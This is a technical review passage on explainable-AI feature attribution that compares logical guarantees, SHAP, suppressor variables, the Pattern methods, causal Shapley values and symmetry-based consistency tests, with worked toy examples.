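Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that SHAP's scores were misleading in almost all the tests, and they find it surprising that the overlap never reached 1. It probably fell short of 1 because of their settings, which give the first five places weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. These add up to 0.97, or 0.94 for Iris, which has four features. The highest overlaps they report are 0.97 for Mux6 and 0.94 for Iris, so some of the rankings were probably identical.

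The low averages on larger datasets show only that the two tools rank features differently. They would show that SHAP is wrong if the guarantee were the right standard, which is the point in dispute. There is also reason to doubt the new scores on MNIST. The sample held about 2,900 images of 784 pixels each, and with so few images, a handful of pixels can easily appear to guarantee a digit when they don't. If the sample is the training data, which the method also permits, nuSHAP shares AXE's weakness with duplicated features and gives half the credit to a copy that the model ignores.

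Huang and colleagues compared AxFi with SHAP and with another logical score, which counts how often a feature appears in abductive explanations. The two logical scores often differed on the top features, although both give nonzero scores to exactly the relevant ones. Proving that a score respects relevance therefore does not determine how it orders the relevant features. For one prediction about whether a released prisoner would reoffend, all three methods ranked the same four features highest, but in different orders: age, prison violations, prior convictions and whether the crime was against property. They differed more on minor features. The number of months served had a SHAP score near zero but clearly nonzero scores under the other two methods.

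### Correctness by degrees

A proof that a set of features is sufficient is either valid or not, but most explainers in use come with no proof. In *Correct Explanations and How to Define Them*, Singh, Cyras and colleagues (2025) keep the formal definitions and measure how far an explainer satisfies them. They call explaining sound if the model behaves as the explanations describe, and complete if the explainer can explain the model's output on any input. Completeness in this sense differs from the completeness axiom and from what Nauta and colleagues call completeness. They specify both properties, with at least one numerical measure of each, for three kinds of explanation: feature importance, rules, and counterfactuals, which describe a change that would have led to a different output.

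Abductive explanations do well on both properties. The explanation {x₁} for the loan model gives the rule "if there is a guarantor, approve", which the model never violates. An abductive explanation also exists for every input, because fixing all the features guarantees the prediction, and we can then drop the unnecessary ones. Attributions are harder to judge for soundness, since a score of −1/8 doesn't by itself specify how the model should behave. We first have to decide whether the score describes an average or a guarantee, so the measures of Singh and colleagues can't settle the dispute over SHAP.

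### How far exact methods scale

The strongest results hold for small or simply structured models. Marques-Silva (2026) reviewed the progress in a conference talk, *Trustable Explainable AI*. For decision trees and several other kinds of model, a program can find an abductive explanation in time that grows only moderately with model size. Larger collections of trees are harder, but programs that solve logical constraints can explain fairly complex ones. For neural networks, researchers first computed plain abductive explanations in 2019, and Marques-Silva sees "no observable improvements since then".

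Scores take more computation than single explanations because they require many sufficiency checks or a full list of contrastive explanations, and that list can grow exponentially with the number of features. Huang and colleagues needed about 0.006 seconds per prediction to compute AxFi for a decision tree on the Adult data. For a boosted model, which adds up many trees, they needed 493 seconds per prediction on the Vehicle data, while SHAP took 0.001 seconds. They had already replaced exact counting with samples of 5,000 inputs. For the scores based on all-or-nothing guarantees, nobody has yet found an exact algorithm that is fast in general.

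Large networks also pose a problem that faster software would not solve. A guarantee must hold for every value of the features the explanation leaves free. In a photograph, those values include pixel patterns no camera would produce, and image classifiers can change their answer after tiny, carefully chosen alterations. An abductive explanation may therefore have to include most of the image, and it would then be correct but of little use to a reader.

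Researchers have two ways around this. One is to ask for a guarantee only within a small distance of the original input. Existing programs can check that no change within that distance alters the prediction, but the guarantee doesn't cover larger changes. The other is to work from samples, as nuSHAP does, and give up the guarantee about the model itself. Even where a full proof is feasible, the software must be correct. Marques-Silva cites work that found bugs in publicly available logic-based explainers, and some researchers have begun to certify explainers.

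## The view that an important feature must carry information about the target

Logical guarantees and removal tests both describe a model without reference to its target, the real outcome developers trained it to predict, such as whether a patient has cancer. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that this leaves out what most readers of an explanation want to know. People use explanations to check models, make discoveries and choose interventions. A radiologist may dismiss a cancer model that relied on tissue known to be healthy. A geneticist may plan an experiment on an unfamiliar gene that a model highlights, and a hospital may change a medication because a mortality model gives it a high importance score. Each assumes that the highlighted feature is statistically associated with the target.

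Haufe and colleagues turn this assumption into a requirement, the Statistical Association Property (SAP):

if eⱼ indicates importance, then Xⱼ and Y are statistically dependent

Here eⱼ is the score of feature Xⱼ, and Y is the target. Two variables are dependent if learning the value of one changes the probabilities for the other. The SAP is a minimum requirement, since an explainer that gave every feature a score of zero would satisfy it. An explainer may give an associated feature a score of zero because a model need not use everything in the data.

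### Suppressor variables

Many explainers lack the SAP because of suppressor variables, features that carry no information about the target by themselves but help a model cancel noise in another feature. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a disease that is equally common in both sexes, but whose diagnostic marker has a different baseline in each. A model that is given the patient's sex can subtract the baseline and make a better diagnosis. A clinician who sees sex among the important features may wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex.

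In the simplest example, Y and X₂ are independent and X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model adds the two features and is always right. Suppose Y = 1 and X₂ = 4. Then X₁ = −3, and the output is −3 + 4 = 1. If we replace X₂ by 0 and leave X₁ alone, the output drops to −3, so a removal test finds X₂ important. X₂ is also relevant in the logical sense, because fixing X₁ alone doesn't guarantee the output. But X₂ is independent of Y, so knowing only that X₂ = 4 gives no information about Y.

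In the second example, Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and both features contain noise:

X₁ = Y + H₁, X₂ = H₂

The noise terms are normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. Because they are correlated, X₂ reveals part of the noise in X₁. The best estimate of that noise is (c·s₁/s₂)·X₂, and the best linear model subtracts it. If we scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, they are

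w₁ = α, w₂ = −α·c·s₁/s₂, where α = 1/√(1 + (c·s₁/s₂)²)

With c = −0.8, s₁² = 1 and s₂² = 0.15, the weights are 0.44 for X₁ and 0.90 for X₂. The uninformative feature, X₂, has about twice the weight of the informative one, and including it raises the model's accuracy from 84 to 95 per cent. The problem therefore also affects linear models, which many people consider easy to interpret.

### Which explainers credit suppressors

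*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works out what a range of methods return for the correlated-noise example. The table gives the score of X₂ under some of these methods.

| Method | Score of the suppressor X₂ |
|---|---|
| Gradient | w₂ |
| LIME | roughly proportional to w₂ |
| Integrated Gradients with baseline x′ | w₂ · (x₂ − x′₂) |
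| SHAP, ignoring correlations | w₂ · x₂ |
| Pixel flipping | α²c²s₁² |
| Permutation importance | 2α²c²s₁² |
| Pattern, FIRM, M-plots | 0 |

The last two scores above zero measure how much the squared error grows when we delete X₂ or shuffle its values across the data. Removal tests like these therefore give higher scores to explainers that assign importance to suppressors. Counterfactual explanations also assign importance to suppressors, because the smallest change that reverses the model's decision involves both features.

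The methods in the bottom row all use the training data. An M-plot, for example, shows the average output among inputs that share a value of X₂. Those inputs also tend to share some of the noise in X₁, and the two effects cancel:

E[f | X₂ = x₂] = α·(c·s₁/s₂)·x₂ − α·(c·s₁/s₂)·x₂ = 0

FIRM, the feature importance ranking measure, is the standard deviation of this average as X₂ varies, so it is zero as well.

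Wilming, Budding and colleagues apply the same idea in a benchmark of 8 × 8 pixel images. The signal, which differs between two classes, appears in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class appears in the upper left and upper right, so a model can use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, and trained linear classifiers that were almost perfectly accurate at the highest strength. They measured how often an explainer scored a random signal pixel above a random non-signal pixel, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

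LIME and two permutation methods levelled off at around 0.6. SHAP and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation did only moderately well, even though the version of SHAP that Wilming and colleagues used accounts for correlations. FIRM and the Pattern methods came close to 1. Some explainers, including the permutation methods, gave the upper right corner much more importance than the lower left, where the signal appears without the distractor.

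These results show which explainers have the SAP, but a low score doesn't prove that an explainer misdescribed the model. The classifiers did put weight on the upper right corner, which is unimportant under Wilming and colleagues' definition.

Suppressors also complicate tests with planted features, such as the stripe of shifted colour that Zhou and colleagues added to bird photographs. The pixels next to the stripe carry no information about the label, but they show what the stripe's colour would have been without the shift, so a network could use them to detect the shift. A correct explanation would then highlight those pixels, and the test would count that as an error.

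Developers who look for shortcuts face a similar ambiguity. A network may rely on a watermark because the watermark predicts the label, or may use it only to remove unwanted variation. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that attributions alone can't distinguish these cases. They may not even show that the network learned anything about watermarks. In slides from March 2026, Clark and colleagues describe three networks trained on pictures of cats and dogs. Watermarks appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats in the first network's training set, on half of each in the second's, and on none in the third's. When the test images had watermarks, explainers gave the watermarks significant importance for all three networks.

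### The Pattern method and its extensions

The Pattern method, which Haufe and colleagues introduced in 2014, replaces each weight of a linear model with a covariance:

aⱼ = Cov(Xⱼ, f(X)) / Var(f(X))

A weight shows how the model uses a feature to recover the signal, while the pattern shows how strongly the recovered signal appears in that feature. For X₁ = Y − X₂, the model's output is Y. Its covariance with X₁ is the variance of Y, and its covariance with X₂ is zero, so the scores are (1, 0).

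This causes a problem when features are duplicated. In the earlier example of the model 3x₁, where x₂ always equals x₁, both features have the same covariance with the output, so both get a score of 1/3. The scores satisfy the SAP if x₁ is associated with the target, because x₂ is then associated with it too, but they don't identify which feature drives the prediction.

*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) presents PatternGAM, which extends the method to models that add up one curve fⱼ for each feature, and sometimes terms for pairs of features. PatternGAM uses the covariance between each curve and the model's total score, then refits each curve to the target separately, which flattens a curve that only removes noise. Clark and colleagues report significant improvements over popular explainers on XAI-TRIS, a set of image benchmarks with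 known answers.

They also applied PatternGAM to mortality predictions from hospital records. One feature was a pure suppressor. Another was somewhat informative, but the model used it in the opposite direction. A third predicted mortality by itself, but the model didn't use it when the other features were available. This third feature resembles the duplicated feature, and someone who wants to know what the model computes should not count it as important.

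PatternLocal, the method in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, handles nonlinear models one prediction at a time. It first fits a linear model with weights w around the input, as LIME does. It then applies this linear model to the training data, gives more weight to examples near the input, and computes

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, w·x) / (Var(w·x) + λ)

where λ is a small constant that keeps the result stable. In a toy example, the features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the target is the sign of s₁s₂. The best model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁s₂, so x₃ serves only to remove d. In a simulation with 2,500 samples, LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient gave x₃ substantial importance, while PatternLocal's score was almost zero.

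The mathematical argument for that zero uses the correlations in the whole dataset, which weaken when we give nearby examples more weight. In a very small neighbourhood, the features vary almost independently, and PatternLocal's scores become proportional to the original weights, including the suppressor's weight. The method therefore needs a neighbourhood small enough to describe the model near the input but large enough to preserve the correlations.

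XAI-TRIS tasks involve classifying 64 × 64 pixel images of shapes made of four blocks. In the versions with suppressors, the background noise is smoothed, so pixels outside a shape correlate with pixels inside it (*EXACT*, 2024). PatternLocal clearly beat the other explainers on the nonlinear tasks, but simple edge detectors did as well or better when the shapes moved and rotated in smoothed noise.

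PatternLocal did less well on brain scans with artificial lesions. One measure was the distance between the attribution and the lesions, where lower is better. PatternLocal scored 0.166, worse than Integrated Gradients at 0.101 and even an edge detector at 0.131. It did best only when the comparison was limited to scores above 0.9, with 0.102 against 0.158 for the next best method. Even then, 83 per cent of its attribution lay outside the lesions, compared with 54 per cent for Integrated Gradients, whose results varied widely between scans. PatternLocal scores whole patches of an image, which limits its precision. It also needs representative training data near the input, and images in which the same position has a similar meaning, as in brain scans but not in holiday photographs.

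### When no single feature is informative

The SAP has its own gap, because it excludes features that are informative only in combination. If two fair coins are tossed and Y is 1 when they land differently, neither coin alone carries any information about Y, but together they determine it. An explainer that credits either coin violates the SAP, although any accurate model must use both. One of the XAI-TRIS tasks has this structure, and its ground truth includes the shapes that jointly determine the label, even though no single pixel in them is associated with the label. PatternLocal therefore succeeds on that task by a broader standard than the SAP.

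Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that looking at one feature at a time is not enough. But they also show how looking at features together can mislead. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test, and the glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate intake, Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is noise. A reading of 129 is what we would expect from a diabetic patient with an intake of 10 or a healthy patient with an intake of 110. Once we know the reading, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely, because it offers another explanation for the high glucose. Shapley values computed from such probabilities give carbohydrates a negative score, as if a large breakfast protected people from diabetes.

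Statisticians call this collider bias. It arises when we condition on a common effect of two causes, in this case the reading. Martin and Haufe's remedy is to calculate what would happen if someone set the other features by hand:

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

The operator do(S) cuts the features in S off from their usual causes. A glucose reading set by hand carries no information about breakfast or diabetes, so carbohydrates get a score of zero. If the two coins cause Y, they still get credit, because setting one coin by hand doesn't change its effect on Y. The method requires a diagram of which variables cause which, and data alone generally isn't enough to construct one.

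### True to the model or true to the data

A simple reply to this argument is that a model that computes X₁ + X₂ depends on X₂ as much as on X₁, and someone auditing the model needs to know that. Haufe and colleagues answer that changing X₂ would not affect this model's output. Both are right because they mean different things by changing X₂.

| | X₁ | X₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case, with Y = 1 | −3 | 4 | 1 |
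| X₂ changes in the input only | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| X₂ changes in the world | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If X₂ changes in the world, X₁ = Y − X₂ changes too, so the sum is still Y. But if someone edits only X₂ in the model's input, X₁ stays the same and the output changes.

Sometimes only the input changes, such as when a sensor fails, a clerk mistypes a number, or an attacker alters a file. If the sensor for X₂ gets stuck at 0 while X₁ still contains the noise, the model will make serious errors, and an auditor who had seen only the Pattern scores (1, 0) would not expect them. But if the noise disappears, the model remains accurate, because X₂ is then 0 and X₁ equals Y.

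Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know which features the model uses, but they argue that this knowledge doesn't explain why the model uses them. If a hiring model puts weight on sex, it may be using sex as evidence about future performance or removing the effect of sex from another feature. An auditor has to find the dependence before investigating its role.

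The same disagreement appears in the choice of a value function for SHAP. Both of the main options average the model's output over the features we don't know:

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ], with X_rest drawn regardless of x_S

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The marginal version keeps the known values and fills in the others from the whole dataset. The conditional version fills them in only with values that occur together with the known ones. The two agree if the features are independent, as in the loan model with the guarantor. They differ when X₁ = Y − X₂. Suppose Y and X₂ are normally distributed around zero with the same variance.

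| What we know | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ = −3 | −3 | −1.5 |
| X₂ = 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The marginal Shapley values are −3 for X₁ and 4 for X₂, the same as the terms the model adds. The conditional values are −0.25 and 1.25. Learning X₂ first doesn't change the conditional average, which is consistent with the SAP, but learning it after X₁ corrects the estimate from −1.5 to 1. The suppressor, X₂, therefore still gets credit, in this case more than the informative feature, X₁. Wilming and colleagues likewise found that conditional SHAP credits the suppressor in the correlated-noise example. Conditional Shapley values reflect the correlations in the data, but an explainer that uses them still doesn't satisfy the SAP.

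Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version is right in general. They call the marginal version "interventional" because it intervenes on the model's input, whereas Martin and Haufe's interventions are in the world. Each version has a known drawback. The marginal one can evaluate the model on impossible combinations of values, much as removal tests do, and the conditional one can credit a feature the model never receives.

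Chen and colleagues demonstrate the second drawback with health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its marginal score was zero, but its conditional score was nonzero because it correlates with the inputs. Crediting an unused feature would be an error in a description of the model's formula, but it could help an auditor if a lender had removed race from its data and kept features that reveal it.

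### Which use favours which side

For a person who wants a different decision from a particular model, Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from the site LendingClub and ranked each applicant's features under both versions. They then set up to ten features to their averages, in order of rank. The predicted risk fell much faster under the marginal ranking. This was bound to happen, because the marginal Shapley value of a feature in a linear model is

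φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the weight and μᵢ the average. That is exactly how much the model's score falls when we set the feature to its average. The experiment confirms that marginal values answer questions about editing inputs one at a time. A real applicant may not be able to do that, since taking a better-paid job in another city, for example, could change income, rent and length of employment together.

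When the goal is discovery, there is a stronger case for requiring important features to carry information about the target. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick a few features from each correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because conditional values also credit genes that the lasso dropped. A researcher can get a similar effect by keeping marginal values and fitting a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Either way, the ranking only suggests candidates for experiments, and the breakfast example shows that a conditional score can point in the wrong direction.

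Both kinds of information are useful for checking whether a model relies on sensible evidence. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that appear both in an ordinary explanation and in a list of features associated with the target. This rule leaves X₁ in the example X₁ = Y − X₂, the feature the model uses when features are duplicated, and nothing in the two-coin example. It can therefore omit features that matter only in combination, and it would also omit the sensor whose failure would ruin the predictions.

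Neither value function contains the causal knowledge needed to choose an intervention in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) calculates what would happen to the other features if someone intervened to set the known ones. For linear models with two features, the result matches the marginal values if the features are correlated only because they share a common cause, and the conditional values if each influences the other. But these calculations still concern the model's output, which can change without the target changing. For example, treating a symptom of a genetic condition may lower the predicted probability of the condition, but the patient will still have the condition.

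## The view that explanations must respect changes that leave the prediction alone

We can find fault with an explanation without first defining what makes a feature important. Suppose a hospital switches its records from Celsius to kelvin, which adds 273.15 to every temperature, and adjusts its model so that every prediction stays the same. Gradient times input now gives a fever of 39 °C about eight times its old score. The patient and the prediction are the same, so the increase can only come from the change of unit.

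The argument for consistency is that if a transformation makes no difference to the model but changes the explanation, the explanation reflects something other than the model. A consistency test requires a transformation that we know does not change the prediction, but it doesn't require planted features or removals. An explainer that always returns the same wrong answer can pass, but a failure seems to prove that something is wrong.

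### A shift that the first layer absorbs

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, call the requirement input invariance. An explainer should respond to a transformation of the input only as far as the model does. They test it with a constant shift like the change from Celsius to kelvin. Each neuron in the first layer of a network f₁ computes

z = w·x + b₁

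before it applies its nonlinear function. They add the same vector m to every input and build a second network f₂, which has the same weights but a different bias in each first-layer neuron:

b₂ = b₁ − w·m

On the shifted input, the neuron computes w·(x + m) + b₁ − w·m, which equals w·x + b₁ because the bias cancels the shift. All later layers therefore receive the same numbers as before, so f₂(x + m) = f₁(x) for every x, and the gradients match too.

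We can do the same to the toy model f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + 0·x₃ by adding 2 to x₁ in every input and subtracting 4 from the output.

| | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 2x₁ + x₂ | 2x₁ + x₂ − 4 |
| Input | (1, 3, 5) | (3, 3, 5) |
| Prediction | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 3, 0) | (6, 3, 0) |

Under gradient times input, x₂ ranked first before the shift and x₁ ranks first after it.

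Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons on pixel values between 0 and 1, then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network's biases to compensate. The original and adjusted networks were both 98.3 per cent accurate. The table shows which explainers gave the same heatmaps for both.

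| Explainer | Same heatmap after the shift? |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Yes |
| Guided Backpropagation | Yes |
| PatternNet | Yes |
| Gradient times input | No |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | No |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | Yes |
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | No |
| PatternAttribution | Yes |

The first three depend on the network's weights or on patterns learned from the data, and the shift changes neither. Like the Pattern method for suppressor variables, PatternAttribution uses covariances, which stay the same when a constant is added to a feature. SmoothGrad got the same result as the explainer it was smoothing.

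A well-chosen shift can even produce almost any heatmap someone wants. To make gradient times input return the scores ŝ for an input x, Kindermans and colleagues solve for the shift:

m = ŝ / (∂f₁/∂x) − x

For the toy model, the shift m = (4, −3, 0) changes the scores from (2, 3, 0) to (10, 0, 0) while the prediction stays at 5. No shift can give x₃ a nonzero score, because its gradient is zero. On MNIST, the target was a hand-drawn cat, and the shift was limited to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The heatmaps from gradient times input, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and Integrated Gradients all showed a cat. Of the methods tested, only PatternAttribution did not. People would notice a cat on a digit, but they might well miss a similar distortion in an explanation of a sound recording.

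### Whether the baseline should move with the data

A defender of Integrated Gradients can reply that the failures come from the baseline. An input of all zeros in the original data becomes (2, 0, 0) after the shift, so that is the baseline to use with the second model. With that baseline, the scores are 2·(3 − 2) = 2 for x₁, 1·(3 − 0) = 3 for x₂ and 0 for x₃, the same as before. The black baseline passed on MNIST for the same reason. Kindermans and colleagues defined black as the smallest pixel value in the data, which moved from 0 to −1 when the images were shifted.

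The scores (6, 3, 0) are also correct, but for a different comparison. They add up to 9, the difference between the prediction of 5 and the second model's output of −4 at a baseline of zeros.

Moving the baseline is harder when nobody knows how the data have shifted. The smallest pixel value is a single number for the whole image, so it can't match a shift that varies from pixel to pixel. When Kindermans and colleagues added a faint checkerboard to every image, the checkerboard appeared in the Integrated Gradients heatmaps with either baseline. Subtracting each pixel's average over the data would undo any shift that is the same for every image, but they note that this doesn't protect against other kinds of transformation.

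Moving the baseline with the data also doesn't determine where the baseline should start. In the original data, a baseline of (0, 0, 0) gives scores of (2, 3, 0), and a baseline of (−2, 0, 0) gives (6, 3, 0). If we move either baseline along with the data, its scores stay the same under every shift. Both explanations are therefore consistent, even though they rank x₁ and x₂ in opposite orders, so we can't use consistency to choose between them.

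The choice of transformation matters as much as the choice of baseline. Suppose we record x₁ in millimetres instead of centimetres, which multiplies it by 10, and reduce its weight from 2 to 0.2. The prediction is still 5 and gradient times input is still (2, 3, 0), but the gradient changes from (2, 1, 0) to (0.2, 1, 0), which reverses its ranking of the first two inputs. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient passes their test only because the two networks have identical weights. If the test had rescaled the data instead of shifting it, the gradient would have failed and gradient times input would have passed.

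The constant-shift test compares two models with different biases, so it doesn't strictly measure consistency as defined at the start. The original toy model returns 9 at (3, 3, 5), so the shift does change its prediction. We can restate the test for a single function by counting the shift as part of the second model. "Add 2 to x₁, then compute 2x₁ + x₂ − 4" is another way to calculate 2x₁ + x₂, and gradient times input gives (2, 3, 0) if we apply it to the whole calculation. The test is therefore close to implementation invariance, the requirement that models with identical outputs get identical explanations. An explainer that fails the test gives explanations that depend on whether we treat the shift as part of the model.

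### Symmetries of a single model

Crabbé and van der Schaar keep the model fixed and transform only the input. They start from a group of symmetries G. This is a set of transformations that includes the one that leaves the input unchanged, the inverse of every transformation, and the combination of any two. Time shifts of an electrocardiogram form a group if the part that runs off the end reappears at the beginning. The model must be invariant under the group, meaning that f(gx) = f(x) for every g in G. Some architectures guarantee this, such as a graph network that returns the same output regardless of the order in which we list the nodes.

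As in the earlier electrocardiogram example, attributions should then be equivariant, and lists of influential training examples should be invariant. Concept-based explanations, which report whether the model's internal representation contains a human concept such as "has a foot", should also be invariant, because listing the points of a scanned chair in a different order doesn't change whether the chair has feet.

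Crabbé and van der Schaar measure the two properties by averaging a similarity s over the group:

Inv(e, x) = (1/|G|) · Σ s[ e(gx), e(x) ]

Equiv(e, x) = (1/|G|) · Σ s[ e(gx), g·e(x) ]

For numerical scores, s is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores have the same proportions. For yes-or-no answers, s is the share that match. Some groups have more than 10³² members, so for those the average is estimated from a random sample of 50 transformations per input. With 1,000 test inputs, the chance that sampling puts the average off by more than 0.02 is less than one in 10,000.

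For example, swapping the inputs of f(x) = x₁ + x₂ doesn't change its output. With a baseline of (1, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the input (3, 1) the scores (2, 1). It gives the swapped input (1, 3) the scores (0, 3), where equivariance requires (1, 2). The cosine similarity of (0, 3) and (1, 2) is 0.89. Leaving the input unchanged gives a similarity of 1, so the average over the two cases is 0.95. The feature with the value 1 lost its entire score in the swap, so an average a little below 1 can hide substantial changes in the scores.

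*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) uses the same function to distinguish a weak and a strong version of this requirement. Weak symmetry requires x₁ and x₂ to receive equal scores when swapping their values changes nothing, as at (2, 2). Strong symmetry also requires the scores to swap when the values do, so x₁'s score at (3, 1) must equal x₂'s score at (1, 3), and vice versa. An explainer that splits the output evenly between equal values, but otherwise gives x₁ all the credit, satisfies only weak symmetry.

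### What guarantees equivariance

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that Integrated Gradients and gradient times input are equivariant under two conditions. Every transformation must only rearrange the features, and it must leave the baseline unchanged. The proof has three steps:

1. Because f(gx) = f(x), the gradient moves with the features: ∇f(gx) = g·∇f(x).
2. Because gx′ = x′, the difference between the input and the baseline moves with them too: gx − x′ = g(x − x′).
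3. Multiplying two lists feature by feature and then rearranging the result is the same as rearranging both lists and then multiplying.

The baseline (1, 0) breaks the second condition because the swap turns it into (0, 1). A baseline of zeros satisfies the condition. The two conditions also guarantee equivariance for explainers that replace one feature at a time with its baseline value.

The plain gradient needs no baseline, and it is equivariant under rotations and sign changes as well as rearrangements. For f(x) = x², changing x from 2 to −2 leaves the output at 4, and the gradient changes from 4 to −4, as equivariance requires. Gradient times input returns 8 both times, so it isn't equivariant, but this is hardly an error, since 2 and −2 contribute equally to the output. Whether scores should transform with the input or stay the same depends on what the scores mean as well as on the symmetry.

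### Experiments on seven kinds of data

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested explainers on models whose symmetries they knew.

| Data | Transformation | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiograms | Shifts in time | Convolutional network |
| Molecules | Reordering the atoms | Graph network |
| Objects made of 1,000 points | Reordering the points | Deep Set |
| Film reviews | Reordering the words | Bag-of-words network |
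| Images of clothing | Shifts | Convolutional network |
| Two collections of photographs | Rotations and reflections | WideResNets, only roughly invariant |

Two attribution methods, Gradient SHAP and Feature Permutation, repeatedly failed on the exactly invariant models. Both use random baselines, which transformations generally change. In the worst clothing examples, the cosine similarity between the expected and actual Gradient SHAP maps was only 0.06 to 0.21. Some of this difference may arise because the baselines change from run to run.

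Methods that find influential training examples through the model's loss were always invariant, because the loss doesn't change unless the prediction does. For methods that compare internal representations, invariance depended on the layer. In a convolutional network, the representation in an early layer still moves with the image, while one taken after pooling over all positions does not. With one of the WideResNets on new photographs, a simple comparison of representations scored 0.64 using an early layer and 0.98 using a late one. Integrated Gradients scored 0.87 on the same photographs.

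That 0.87 came from a model that was only roughly invariant, and Crabbé and van der Schaar found that small departures from invariance can greatly change attributions. As they trained one such network, its predictions stayed almost invariant while its gradients lost their equivariance. They saw a similar loss in convolutional networks whose architecture did not guarantee shift invariance and that had instead learned it from shifted training examples.

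The function 5 + 0.001·sin(1000x) shows how this can happen. Its output stays within 0.001 of 5, so the model is almost invariant to x. But its gradient is cos(1000x), which swings between −1 and 1. The gradient is correct at every point, and it describes a ripple too small to matter. When a model is almost invariant, therefore, a change in the explanation may accurately reflect a trivial effect, and inconsistency no longer proves an error. Crabbé and van der Schaar themselves advise against assuming that an explainer that is robust on an invariant model will remain so on a nearly invariant one.

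They also compared their equivariance score with a measure of sensitivity to small changes in the input. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to −0.62 on electrocardiograms, so neither test can replace the other.

### Averaging over the symmetries

An explainer that fails can be repaired by averaging. Crabbé and van der Schaar run it on every transformed version of the input and take the mean:

e_inv(x) = (1/|G|) · Σ e(gx)

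The result is exactly invariant because transforming x first only changes the order of the terms. They applied this to concept-based explanations of electrocardiograms and clothing. Invariance rose steadily with the number of transformations until it was perfect. They still prefer explainers that are invariant by design, and recommend interpreting an average as an explanation of the whole class of equivalent inputs.

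Attributions need an extra step, since a plain average would smear the scores across positions. We have to reverse each transformation before averaging:

e_eq(x) = (1/|G|) · Σ g⁻¹·e(gx)

For x₁ + x₂ with the baseline (1, 0), the scores at (3, 1) are (2, 1). The scores at the swapped input (1, 3) are (0, 3), which become (3, 0) when swapped back. The average is (2.5, 0.5) at (3, 1) and (0.5, 2.5) at (1, 3), so the repaired explainer is equivariant. Its scores at (3, 1) still differ from the (3, 1) that a baseline of zeros would give. Averaging over the swap has the same effect as averaging over the baselines (1, 0) and (0, 1), which removes the asymmetry but doesn't make the baseline a good one.

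### Explainers for vision transformers

Recent work applies this averaging to vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels. Moving the image by a few pixels changes which pixels share a patch, so these networks aren't exactly invariant under shifts, and their heatmaps often show the grid of patches. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, treat each layer as a matrix that multiplies its input, where the matrix itself depends on the input. The gradient mixes the effect of this matrix with the way the matrix would change if the input changed. DAVE drops the second part, which can fluctuate wildly, and combines the matrices of all layers into a single W. It then averages over small random transformations τ and a little noise ε:

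DAVE(x) = E[ τ⁻¹( W(τ(x + ε)) ) ] ⊙ x

Here ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. On DeiT-III, one of the four standard transformers tested, DAVE's highest score fell on the right object 65.8 per cent of the time, compared with 53.8 per cent for the next best explainer. On ViT-B, another of the four, DAVE led by only 1.8 percentage points, and a competitor placed more of its total attribution inside the object. Each explanation takes 50 samples.

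These figures measure localisation, which penalises an explainer for correctly highlighting the background, and they don't measure consistency directly. The method also reduces correctness. Wróbel and colleagues accept that the grid patterns contribute to the model's behaviour, but remove them because they reveal little about any single image. That makes sense for someone who wants to know what set an image apart, but a developer who wants to know whether the network depends on where the patch boundaries fall would lose the evidence.

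The average isn't exactly equivariant, either. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses the same procedure with rotations of up to 10 degrees, shifts of up to 5 per cent and random flips. It doesn't claim exact equivariance, because these transformations don't form a group. Two rotations of 10 degrees make one of 20, which is outside the range, so transforming the input no longer just reorders the terms in the average.

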